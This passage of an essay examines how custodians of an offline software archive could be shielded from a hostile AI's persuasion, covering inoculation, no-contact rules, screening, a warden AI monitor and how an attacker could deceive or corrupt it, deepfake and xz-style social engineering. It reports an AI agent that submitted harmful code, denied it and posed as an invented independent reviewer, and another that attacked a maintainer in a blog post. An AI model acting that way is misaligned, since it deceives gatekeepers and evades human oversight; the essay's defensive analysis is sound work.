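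Psychologists have a longer-established method, inoculation, in which people practise on weakened versions of arguments they may meet later. William McGuire developed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a 2010 review by Banas and Rains confirmed that it works and that some of the protection extends to arguments the training did not cover. That would matter a good deal against an AI that used arguments nobody had thought of. Smith and colleagues give average effects of 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations for that review, which also covered simple forewarning. At that size, the average trained person would resist better than about 65% of untrained people, which is helpful but far from immunity.

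Workplace training has a poorer record. In a trial at UC San Diego Health, researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports no significant relationship between recently completing the compulsory annual course and falling for the emails. According to HealthTech's *Out-Phishing* (2025), the failure rate of trained employees was only 1.7% lower than that of untrained employees. Employees who finished an interactive lesson failed 19% less often afterwards, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*, but very few finished one, and those who did may already have been more careful.

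The same trial also gives some evidence about repeated attempts. SC Media UK's *Research* reports that 56% of the employees clicked on at least one malicious link, more than a quarter failed at least twice, and nearly 10% failed three times or more. If every employee had been equally likely to fail each test, and 56% failed at least once, we would expect about 18% to fail twice or more and 4% three times or more. The actual figures were considerably higher, so some employees were probably much more susceptible than others. An archive could use repeated drills to identify the more susceptible people before giving them keys. But over half of the employees failed at least once in only eight months, and the test emails could not reply to them as a persuasive AI could.

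### How long persuasion lasts

The effect of persuasion needs to last only a few minutes if a custodian can open the archive on the spot, but how quickly it wears off matters if she has to wait.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people in their policy experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the statements again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they donated.

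A wait of several months would therefore remove most of the effect of one conversation, but hospitals without computers couldn't wait that long. Nobody measured these opinions after a day or a week, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier experiments in which the effects lasted for weeks. A short delay may help more by giving custodians time to check a request than by letting the persuasion fade.

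The AI could also keep talking during the delay. It isn't known whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes only about a tenth as far as one open conversation did.

### From paid volunteers to custodians

A 13-point shift on a policy scale can't be converted into the chance that a custodian breaks a rule she has sworn to keep. The custodian in the earlier example is 1% confident that the archive should open and will open it only at 90%. If the 13 points carried over directly, she would reach 14% and keep it shut. But in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI that had earned participants' trust moved their confidence by an average of 61 points out of 100 on questions they had been almost certain about. Current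 AI can evidently change people's minds much more on some questions than on others, and whether to open the archive might be either kind of question.

A custodian would have several protections that the participants lacked. The participants were giving an opinion or answering a quiz, and someone who hears a good argument has good reason to change her answer. A custodian who changed hers would break a promise and fail at a job that may be part of how she sees herself. She would also know she had an adversary, and that knowledge roughly halved the effect in the political experiments. High stakes should make her more careful, though she could be careful and still not know which answer is right. She might also know the subject well. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

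Other differences favour the AI. It could spend months becoming useful to her before it asked for anything, and the experiments with repeated advice suggest that this would help. It might also have her medical records and years of her email, though the evidence on whether personal data makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one group that found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small gains from personalisation.

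A hostile AI would presumably also be more capable than the models in these experiments, though here too it's uncertain how much more persuasive that would make it. The second of those groups found that a model's scale mattered less than how many facts it supplied, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between five leading models. But those comparisons involved systems of broadly similar ability, so they can't show how persuasive a far more capable one would be.

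If the AI openly asks a guardian to connect the archive to a network, all her protections apply, and she is probably much harder to persuade than a paid volunteer. If the request looks like a routine update, those protections may never apply, and she might be no harder to persuade than the students who abandoned correct answers about physics.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment has used trained, paid guardians with a rule to follow. Researchers could hire people who do similar work, such as system administrators or bank vault staff, for several months. Each guardian would control a dummy archive under written rules about when to open it and what to add. They would also have ordinary duties, and requests would arrive through their usual channels.

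Some of the requests would have to be genuine. Guardians would lose part of a bonus for refusing a genuine request or granting a false one, because otherwise their best strategy would be to refuse everything. One group would face an AI, another would face skilled human persuaders, and a third would receive fixed messages like those in a phishing drill. The third group would be needed to separate the effect of persuasion from carelessness. The researchers would count false releases and missed recoveries instead of asking people their opinions, and would record requests to connect the archive separately from requests to add a file.

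Such a trial would need about 430 guardians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 10% gave in to the AI and 5% to the humans. Paying each guardian in three groups £3,000 a month for three months would cost nearly £12 million in wages. A cheaper version could add live conversations to the phishing drills that employers already run. Their participants would be employees doing their real jobs, as they were at UC San Diego Health, unlike those in any of the persuasion experiments.

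Even a well-funded trial would have limits. Guardians would have to agree beforehand to some deception, which would make them more wary, and no ethics board would allow serious threats. If many guardians gave in anyway, that would be strong evidence against relying on their determination. A result in which hardly any gave in would be reassuring about the model tested, but less so about a stronger one.

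The researchers would also have to decide what to publish. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work of Hackenburg and colleagues, withholds most of the transcripts, partly because developers could use conversations labelled with their outcomes to train more persuasive models. A record of what had worked on trained guardians would be even more dangerous, so the researchers might have to publish only the counts and have independent reviewers read the transcripts in private.

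## Whether custodians can be cut off from all AI contact

Warnings and training weaken an AI's persuasion but don't stop it, so a cautious archive might bar its custodians from all contact with AI. A no-contact rule forbids them to receive anything an AI has produced, including conversation, documents, pictures, recordings and software, whether or not it is labeled as AI-made. The rule also covers advice from AI systems that everyone considers friendly, because a custodian can't tell a friendly system from a hostile one imitating it, or know whether a hostile AI has tampered with the friendly one since she last used it.

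The Catholic Church imposes something similar whenever cardinals elect a pope. According to The Papal Visit's *Observance of Secrecy*, the cardinals may not read newspapers, listen to the radio, watch television or exchange messages with anyone outside. In 2025, officials sealed the cardinals' phones, laptops and radios in labelled bags, according to The Journal. The BBC's *Conclave* describes searches for hidden microphones and the use of jammers to block phone and wi-fi signals. The cardinals still needed food and medical care, so about 100 cooks, cleaners, nurses, drivers and other staff also swore an oath of secrecy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ahead of the conclave, Vatican staff must vow secrecy* (2025).

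But a modern conclave lasts only days, and an archive needs custodians for years. Few people would accept such conditions for that long. The archive could impose the full rule only when an incident begins, or keep a small crew in seclusion and replace it every few weeks. Either way, the custodians would spend most of their lives in contact with ordinary AI systems, and might already trust one of them before their seclusion began.

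### Screening without reading

Someone has to screen what the custodians receive. The screeners should hold no keys, so that an AI that persuades one of them still has no vote on opening the archive. They should not screen messages by judging whether they are true, harmless or written by a human, because they would have to read them, which would give the AI a way to persuade them. A custodian who judged her own messages this way would have to read the ones that screening is meant to keep from her.

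Reading false claims can affect even people who do it for a living. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, showed news headlines to 199 content moderators in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting some of the headlines were. Later they judged 48.5% of those headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of headlines they had not seen before. Nieman Lab (2019) quotes a moderator of Facebook posts who said colleagues had come to believe the conspiracy theories they were supposed to be moderating.

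But the measured effect of repetition is small, and Lin and colleagues eliminated it for false headlines by asking moderators to judge accuracy from the start, as a screener would. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, note that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. Repetition alone probably wouldn't win over a screener. The greater danger is an argument the AI has written for that particular screener, which these experiments did not test.

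The screeners should therefore ask where an item came from, when it was made and who has handled it since. The table shows how this might work.

| What comes in | Form in which custodians receive it | What the screeners check |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Plain containers, without the original packaging | That staff bought it from shops chosen by lot |
| Medicine | From a doctor who lives on site under the same rule | Seals and batch numbers |
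| Family news | Visits, or letters that a relative writes by hand in front of a screener | The relative's identity, and that she has brought no notes or devices |
| Books, films and manuals | Copies made before 2022 | The age of the copy |
| Requests to open the archive | A form with a few permitted entries, which a known official brings in person | The official's identity, and that the form contains nothing else |
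| New software | Sealed media, which stay in quarantine | Records of who wrote the software and with what tools |

These checks have gaps. A relative can repeat, in her own handwriting, what an AI has told her. Someone also has to be able to grant exceptions, such as for a dying parent or an unusual illness. According to Scoop's *A Day in the Life of the Conclave*, cardinals in 2005 could write to outsiders only if a committee of cardinals recognised their reasons as serious and urgent. An archive could likewise forbid custodians to grant themselves exceptions, although the AI would then have a reason to approach whoever grants them.

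The 2022 cut-off reflects how quickly AI-written text has spread. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that almost no web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text before 2022, but about 24% did by August 2026. If a technician printed ten current pages at random, the chance that at least one contained such text would be 94%. If he printed only from the web's most central sites, where the share is 11.6%, the chance would still be 71%.

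Nearly all of that text has nothing to do with a hostile AI, but checking its origin can't separate the harmless part from the rest. A strict rule would therefore exclude much recent technical writing, along with any security patch that a programmer wrote with an AI's help, and unpatched flaws would accumulate in the archived software. An exemption for software would let those patches in, but it would also reopen the route that Jia Tan used to get a backdoor into xz.

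### What the rule achieves

People who think no listener is safe fear that some message would persuade a custodian to make a false release. If the rule against AI contact works, she never receives that message, however persuasive it is. Even a partly successful rule could greatly reduce the risk. The earlier custodian, with a 0.1% chance of giving in on each day of contact, had a 97% risk over ten years of daily contact. If accidents exposed her to the AI only one day a year, her ten-year risk would be 1%.

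The archive can also check whether people are following the rule against AI contact, for example by searching a room for a phone or counting the seals on a bag. It has no way to check a custodian's promise to resist persuasion before an AI tries to persuade them.

Some custodians will come into contact with AI despite the precautions. A custodian who does should report it at once, stand down and hand her key to a trained substitute while others investigate. Her feeling that the message did not affect her should count for little. She might return after a waiting period if the contact was brief and accidental, but she should lose the key permanently if she concealed it.

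A harsher penalty could make things worse. Vatican staff face automatic excommunication for breaking their oath, which may well deter deliberate leaks. But a custodian who glimpsed a message on a delivery driver's phone, and expected to lose her career over it, would have a strong reason not to report it.

The AI could also use the breach procedure to keep the archive shut. Five of the seven custodians in the example must agree to open it. If the AI got a message to three of them and all three honestly stood down, the remaining four could not open it, even for a genuine recovery. Substitutes would solve this, but each is another person the AI might corrupt. Lowering the requirement to four would be a mistake, because the AI could then weaken the archive's protection just by sending messages.

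### Recognising what an AI has made

When the records of an item's origin are missing, staff may have to judge from the item itself whether AI made it, and most people do this badly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50–52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. In other research, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. Professional experience doesn't help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

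In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report the same failure with news. They also report that accuracy fell after about 30 items, as people began to call more of them fake, which would be a serious problem for a screener with a full day's post. However, only about 2% of their items were human-written, and their figures are inconsistent. They report 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, but also say that each person made at least five, which would total more than 5,000.

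People who often use AI for writing are much better at recognizing AI-written text than people who never do. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to judge whether articles were written by a human or an AI. The four who never used AI for writing caught 57% of the AI-written articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, and they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who used it frequently caught 93% and flagged about 4% of the human articles. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

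A no-contact rule could therefore leave custodians bad at detecting AI-generated material without knowing it, and they might also reject real material. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that analysts who rarely used AI wrongly flagged 40.5% of real photographs as AI-generated, compared with 18.5% for those who used it daily. Training raised daily users' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and rare users' by only 2.9, and the smaller gain may have been due to chance. A custodian who dismisses a genuine photograph of a dismantled data centre makes a missed recovery more likely.

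It is probably best to appoint heavy AI users as screeners and keep only the custodians away from AI. Even excellent screeners would let some messages through. The five experts missed one of the 150 AI-written articles, and at that rate an AI that sent 100 messages would have about an even chance of getting at least one past them. Those articles also came from 2024 models, and a hostile AI would try much harder to sound human.

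Custodians without AI would also have trouble checking software updates and evidence that the AI has gone. An update may contain more code than seven people could read in a year, and the evidence might run to thousands of pages of network records. The custodians would have to rely on outside experts, who would probably use AI tools to keep up, so the custodians would still be acting on AI output.

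### Small favours at Clinton

No known study has measured how long people can live under such a rule before they break it. Curiosity would presumably tempt custodians to break it, since a message they must not read is more interesting than most others they receive. After months of seclusion, a lonely custodian might also welcome any friendly voice. Prisons offer evidence of how prolonged contact with inmates can affect guards, though not of what isolation does.

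Two murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility in New York State in June 2015 with the help of two employees. One was Joyce Mitchell, who supervised them in the prison's tailor shop. WTKR's *Ex-prison worker Joyce Mitchell's confession* (2015) gives her account of how it began. Matt talked to her every day and made her feel special. He asked her to phone his daughter to check whether a painting had arrived, and she did, although she knew it was wrong. She then bought him boxing gloves in return for a portrait of her children, and later she brought in tools.

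The other employee was Gene Palmer, an officer with 27 years' service who liked the prisoners' paintings. According to KREM's *5 ways inmates escaped 'Little Siberia' prison*, which summarises the state Inspector General's 2016 report, Palmer first gave them art supplies. He then escorted Matt around the metal detectors, warned him of possible cell searches, and finally passed on frozen meat with tools inside. His lawyer said Palmer did not know about the tools, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Frozen meat*. If that is true, Palmer helped with the escape while believing he was doing another small favour.

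The Inspector General dated the escape plan to January 2015, but Mitchell had asked for the portrait the previous November. The friendship apparently came before the plan, and the prisoners later used it. A custodian who relies on a helpful AI for years could be in a similar position if that AI became hostile or a hostile one replaced it. This is a reason to limit AI contact before any incident as well as after one.

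Clinton is a single case, known because the prisoners escaped, so it can't show how often staff give in. Mitchell also faced pressure besides friendliness. She said that Matt had sexually assaulted her, and in an interview that Time reported, she said she had refused to bring tools until he threatened to hurt her husband. By then she had broken enough rules that reporting him would have exposed her as well.

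The prison already had rules that should have stopped this. The Inspector General found that staff were supposed to search employees' belongings routinely but did not, according to WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016). Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-Profile Escape* adds that officials began investigating Mitchell's relationship with Sweat in February 2015 but failed to interview relevant witnesses. A no-contact rule is easier to check than a promise, but that helps only if somebody keeps checking after years without incident.

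The same thing nearly happened again. BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) describes another worker in the same tailor shop who exchanged love letters with a prisoner in 2017 and smuggled in sweets and cash. This time an officer noticed her behaving strangely, and police arrested her. The Inspector General recommended more training on manipulation, more cameras and a better view of the tailor shops. The lesson for an archive is that colleagues should report a custodian's first forbidden phone call, when the custodian has little to hide and can still stop.

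### Short, slow messages on the record

An archive that can't enforce complete silence could restrict communication instead. Short messages leave less room for evidence and argument, although the AI in Hackenburg's experiments kept about 70% of its effect when the researchers limited the speed and length of its messages. Delaying each message by a day would stop the AI from answering every doubt as it arises and give the custodians time to consult one another. If the archive logged every message and showed the log to all seven custodians, they could catch an AI that told them different stories, but they would also all read its best argument.

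Nobody appears to have tested these measures together on people guarding anything. Delay and logging require few resources and would be worth having even if they helped only slightly.

The narrowest useful channel is a fixed list of messages. If an official can choose only among 16 agreed entries, such as "hospitals need clean computers" or "keep the archive shut", each choice conveys four bits of information, too little for flattery or a clever argument. An AI could still send a false entry, so the custodians would need evidence from elsewhere before acting on it, but they would be judging a plain claim instead of resisting a persuader. The list would also fail in an emergency its designers had not foreseen.

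### A second AI that gives warnings

Another possibility is to let custodians read AI messages while a second AI, which Wachowiak and colleagues call a warden, checks them for manipulation. After each message, the warden either does nothing or sends the reader a private note explaining what looks wrong and what to do about it, but it cannot block anything. In their experiment with 120 people, these notes more than halved a hostile assistant's success rate.

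The warden cut the hostile assistant's success by 45 percentage points when participants were choosing an investment and by 39 when they were deciding which files to share. When they were choosing between two job candidates, the reduction was only 19 points and may have been due to chance. A biased account of a candidate is harder to distinguish from ordinary discussion than a request for access to a whole computer. Similarly, custodians might find it harder to spot a hostile proposal to replace one file than one to connect the archive.

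The warden also made participants somewhat warier of honest assistants, but some of this caution was sensible. Participants who refused an honest request to open a folder usually offered to send the particular file instead. A custodian could similarly respond to an honest request by releasing one copy of one program. But if the request was for the whole archive, extra caution could contribute to a missed recovery.

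Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which a language model played the listener. Hostile models succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% of those with a weak warden and 10.8% of those with a warden as capable as the attacker. The weak warden's result is encouraging because custodians could probably store a weak warden but could not count on having one that matched a hostile AI. However, the simulated listeners followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, so these figures are a poor guide to how custodians would behave.

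The attackers in these experiments were also not trying to defeat the warden. Their published instructions were to persuade the listener and did not mention that another AI was watching. The warden has to read everything the attacker writes, so a hostile AI that knew about the warden could write messages to deceive it or make it malfunction.

After a general compromise, the custodians might have no warden they could trust. The hostile AI could have altered the warden's software or the computer it runs on, or the warden's supplier could have built it on the same model as the hostile AI. A corrupted warden would be more dangerous than none. Participants rated their trust in the honest warden at 3.9 out of 5, and custodians who trusted a corrupted one might dismiss a genuine warning because the warden had labeled it as manipulation.

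A custodian who reads the warden's notes is also breaking the no-contact rule, since an AI wrote them. An archive could reduce both dangers by storing a copy of the warden from before the incident, running it on a machine that has never been connected to a network, and letting it do nothing except switch on a red light. But this would lose much of the benefit. In the simulations, the attacker succeeded 23 percentage points more often when the warden could only give an alert than when it could explain itself. The light would be more useful to the screeners, who could hold back a flagged message without understanding what was wrong with it.

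## Manipulation through other people and false information

The no-contact rule stops a custodian from seeing or hearing anything an AI has produced, but it can't stop an AI from influencing her through other people. Her husband may use an AI system at work, and the minister she answers to may read AI-written briefings. If a hostile AI convinces either of them that the archive must open, she will hear its case from someone she trusts, in that person's own words.

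The archive can isolate its seven custodians, but not everyone they listen to. Suppose each custodian has 20 relatives, friends and colleagues whose opinions they take seriously, and the AI has a 1% chance of winning over each of these 140 people. The chance that it wins over at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 76%. But that person must then convince the custodian, and will probably be much less persuasive than the AI. If each person won over has a 5% chance of succeeding, the AI's chance of convincing at least one custodian this way is about 7%. These percentages are invented, and an AI that kept returning to the same people would have a better chance.

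During a long shutdown, custodians can expect their relatives to plead with them to open the archive, whether or not an AI has encouraged or threatened those relatives. Officials are more dangerous, because custodians are supposed to take their requests seriously. A minister who sincerely believes that the AI has gone will sign a real order, and custodians who check his signature, identity and authority will find nothing wrong.

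### The Arup video call

An AI that can't persuade the minister could imitate him. Human criminals did something similar to the engineering firm Arup in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) reports that he suspected phishing, but dropped his doubts after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. They were all deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. According to Fortune (2024), Arup lost $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

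The employee was suspicious early enough to prevent the fraud, but the thieves supplied evidence that reassured him. The design magazine Dezeen reports that he discovered the fraud after raising the matter with Arup's headquarters. If he had done so before the first transfer, the firm would probably have lost nothing.

In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said that the thieves had compromised none of the firm's systems. He later tried to make a deepfake of himself with free software. The attempt took about 45 minutes and the result wasn't very convincing, but he was a beginner working alone.

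Custodians have some advantages over Arup's employee. Companies move money routinely, but an order to open the archive would be extraordinary, and one custodian could not carry it out alone. The employee also had a reason not to ask around, because the matter was supposedly confidential. An archive could treat any request for secrecy as grounds for refusal. However, his call to headquarters exposed the fraud because the thieves did not control Arup's telephones, and a hostile AI might control the custodians' telephones.

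### How the xz maintainer lost control

The attack on xz is the closest precedent for a patient attempt to alter an archive. Jia Tan's useful patches earned trust, but invented critics seem to have been a major reason he gained control of the project. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* lists seven messages that two of these critics sent to the project between April and June 2022. The first complaint was that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, had ignored Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of the patches.

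Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. One correspondent said he was sorry to hear it, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. On 29 June, 68 days after the first complaint, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". Collin was tired, his users appeared to have lost patience with him, and a competent volunteer was there to help, so no clever argument about software was needed.

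Over the next two years, Jia Tan took over more of the project's oversight. He arranged for Google's automated testing service to send him its bug reports, and he moved the project's website to a place he controlled. Another apparent outsider, "Hans Jansen", contributed code in 2023 that the backdoor later relied on, and returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the infected version. The Intercept (2024) describes separate groups of accounts, one pressing for a new maintainer and the other for quick distribution.

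By then Collin himself was vouching for the attacker. On 20 March 2024, nine days before the public learned of the backdoor, he proposed listing Jia Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of the compression code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Cox finds no sign that Collin meant harm. If the kernel's developers had met Collin in person and asked whether the proposal was his, he could honestly have said yes.

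An archive with seven custodians would not depend on one exhausted volunteer, though its custodians could also become exhausted after months of seclusion. Others may have tried the xz attackers' approach. Openwall (2024) reproduces an alert about emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript software. Using several names, the senders asked to become maintainers and urged the foundation to fix "critical vulnerabilities" without giving details, which a capable AI could easily supply.

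Altered files can also remain available after they are discovered. According to the security company Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, researchers in August 2025 found the xz backdoor in a dozen ready-made Debian systems that anyone could still download. Debian's developers declined to remove the systems because they considered them historical artefacts. That may be reasonable for a historical collection. But the custodians of a recovery archive would have to separate infected versions from usable ones, because people might rebuild hospitals from it.

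### An AI agent that invented a reviewer

In July 2026, an AI agent used invented people in much the same way, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

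In the worst run, Mythos 5 apparently mistook a real open-source project for part of the test and submitted harmful code to it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's outline of what followed. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as a reviewer who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent delayed the reviewer's comment so that it would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then thanked the invented reviewer for the "independent verification". The episode lasted about 34 hours, whereas the people behind Jia Tan had needed more than two months of complaints to get what they wanted.

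The agent failed because the project's maintainer refused the code. But SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* credits the warning to Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. He found the code by chance, according to OODA Loop's *How a Texas student blew the whistle*. Two apparent users explained in detail why he was wrong, but he maintained his position.

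The incident is good evidence that a current model will invent people to pressure a gatekeeper when this helps it finish a task, but poor evidence of how often this happens. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but most of these actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI had also given some agents the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though other agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

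Experts disagree about how much to blame the model. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies deceptive AI, replies that several developers' models now use methods nobody authorised, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the instructions and concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them.

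The agent may also have thought that its targets were fictional. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models. For a custodian, the AI's beliefs about her matter less than its behaviour, because the maintainer was under the same pressure whether or not the agent thought he was real.

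AISI concedes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. In both this attack and the xz attack, the person who raised the alarm had no part in approving the code, and could examine it because it was public. An archive that kept proposed changes secret would lose this protection. It could instead publish each change and allow several weeks for objections before the custodians voted. A hostile AI might then send false objections to block a good patch, but a delayed patch is usually less harmful than a backdoor.

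### Agreement among people who may not exist

Agreement among witnesses is persuasive because independent people seldom make the same mistake. Suppose a custodian thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI has gone, and three engineers tell her it has. She believes each would certainly say so if it were true, and would say so one time in ten if it were false. If they reached their conclusions independently, her confidence should rise to 91%. If all three are repeating one report, or are one AI using three names, it should rise only to 9%. She therefore needs to know where the engineers got their information, not just how many agree.

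Researchers have not settled how strongly people respond to several AI systems that agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes earlier evidence as mixed and cites one study in which people treated AI as a search tool and did not take agreement among several systems as a sign of reliability. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI agents worked towards a shared description over 40 rounds of paired exchanges. People were less willing to adopt a partner's wording if they thought the partner was an AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group. It would protect custodians even less against invented colleagues they believed were human.

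### News and slow influence

A hostile AI could also try to change what everyone around the archive believes. It might spread reports that engineers had destroyed the last copy of the AI, that other countries had opened their archives safely, and that patients were dying because this one was shut. The report about patients could well be true, which would make the others more believable. Labels on AI-made stories would probably help as little as labels on chatbots do. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label credited an AI or a human expert.

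Refusing could also make a custodian unpopular. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that an AI agent allegedly wrote a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, accusing him of "ego and insecurity". The agent apologised the next day, but a hostile AI could keep up such a campaign for months.

The best evidence against the power of slow, hidden influence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot for everyday use by 3,160 people. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept the unmodified chatbot for the full eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive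 conversation about the policy. When the answers are counted as votes, the covert arguments moved opinion by about 1 percentage point and the single open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, although a more sensitive measure detected a very small effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue for the policy. It raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered an argument about it. When it did raise the policy, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity doesn't fully explain its weaker effect, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people it reached changed their views only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation. Users whose habits gave it more openings heard more of its arguments but were no more persuaded. Users of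 the covert version were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

This should reassure a custodian who worries that occasional slanted remarks from a relative or a newspaper will gradually weaken her resolve without her noticing. The effect did not clearly grow over the eight weeks, so there is no basis for scaling it up to ten years.

The reassurance is weaker when the subject comes up all the time, as the archive would in a custodian's family during a shutdown. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to present social media favourably to some of them. Those users' views moved about half as far as views did in the open conversation about basic income, and about 60% of the change remained three weeks later.

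Another experiment suggests that AI may be better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not increase it. A custodian who came to doubt the rules might stop following them, though one who only became unsure whether the AI was gone would still keep the archive shut.

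The covert chatbot was also trying to change an opinion, whereas a hostile AI could succeed by changing only what a custodian believes has happened. Arup's employee already believed he should follow his employer's instructions, but he was wrong about who was giving them. Similarly, a custodian could remain convinced that the archive must stay shut while the AI is active, and open it because she believes false reports that the AI has gone. Velez and colleagues did not test invented events, and their participants could still check the chatbot's claims against ordinary news. A small average effect on thousands of people is therefore weak evidence of how a few custodians would respond if the AI had forged most of their information.

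### Checks the AI does not control

Custodians can limit indirect influence by agreeing, before any incident, on the only grounds for opening the archive. For example, they might require inspectors they chose themselves to visit a list of data centres and confirm that the machines there no longer worked. The custodians could still read about the suffering outside and care about it, but a news report would not count, however alarming or widely believed, and neither would a relative's plea or the number of people demanding access.

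An independent channel is a means of checking a message that the sender did not choose and cannot control. If a custodian receives an order by telephone, she should not call back on a number the caller gives her. After a widespread compromise, she should not trust the telephone at all, and might send a courier to the official's office with a handwritten question. In-person confirmation is a stronger check, because someone who knows the official meets him and asks whether he gave the order. Genuine officials would have to pass the same checks, which could cause delays in a real emergency.

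The table shows how these defences apply to the main indirect routes.

| Route | Grounds fixed in advance | Independent channel | Confirmation in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persuaded relative | Helps, because pleas do not count | Little help | Little help |
| A persuaded official | Helps, unless he can change the grounds | Confirms that the order is real | Confirms that the order is real |
| A forged order | Helps if an order alone is not enough | Exposes the forgery if the AI cannot intercept the check | Exposes the forgery |
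| Invented colleagues | Helps, because numbers do not count | Helps if it reaches people the custodian already knows | Exposes them, because nobody can meet them |
| False news | Helps if the grounds do not depend on news | Helps only if the other source did not rely on the same reports | Helps only if the witness saw the events |

Independent channels and personal meetings work well against impostors, but not against people who are honestly mistaken. A deceived messenger believes what he says, so he can pass a lie detector test, and if he is an old friend of the custodian, he will be even more convincing. The custodians should ask how he knows rather than whether he is honest, then ask whoever told him the same question, and continue until they reach someone who saw the evidence directly.

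This may reveal that a minister's confidence rests on a briefing based on a monitoring network that the AI could have altered. It will not always be enough, because an inspector who has walked through a data centre can truthfully report that every machine in it was dead, yet the AI may still be running in a building that was not on his list.

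## Whether custodians can bind themselves in advance

Even careful custodians may come to believe a false report, so they might do well to limit in advance how they could act on it. A precommitment is a step people take now that removes or penalises a choice someone might later talk them into. In the best-known example, from Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song but feared that it would lure him into danger, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to keep him there if he tried to get free.

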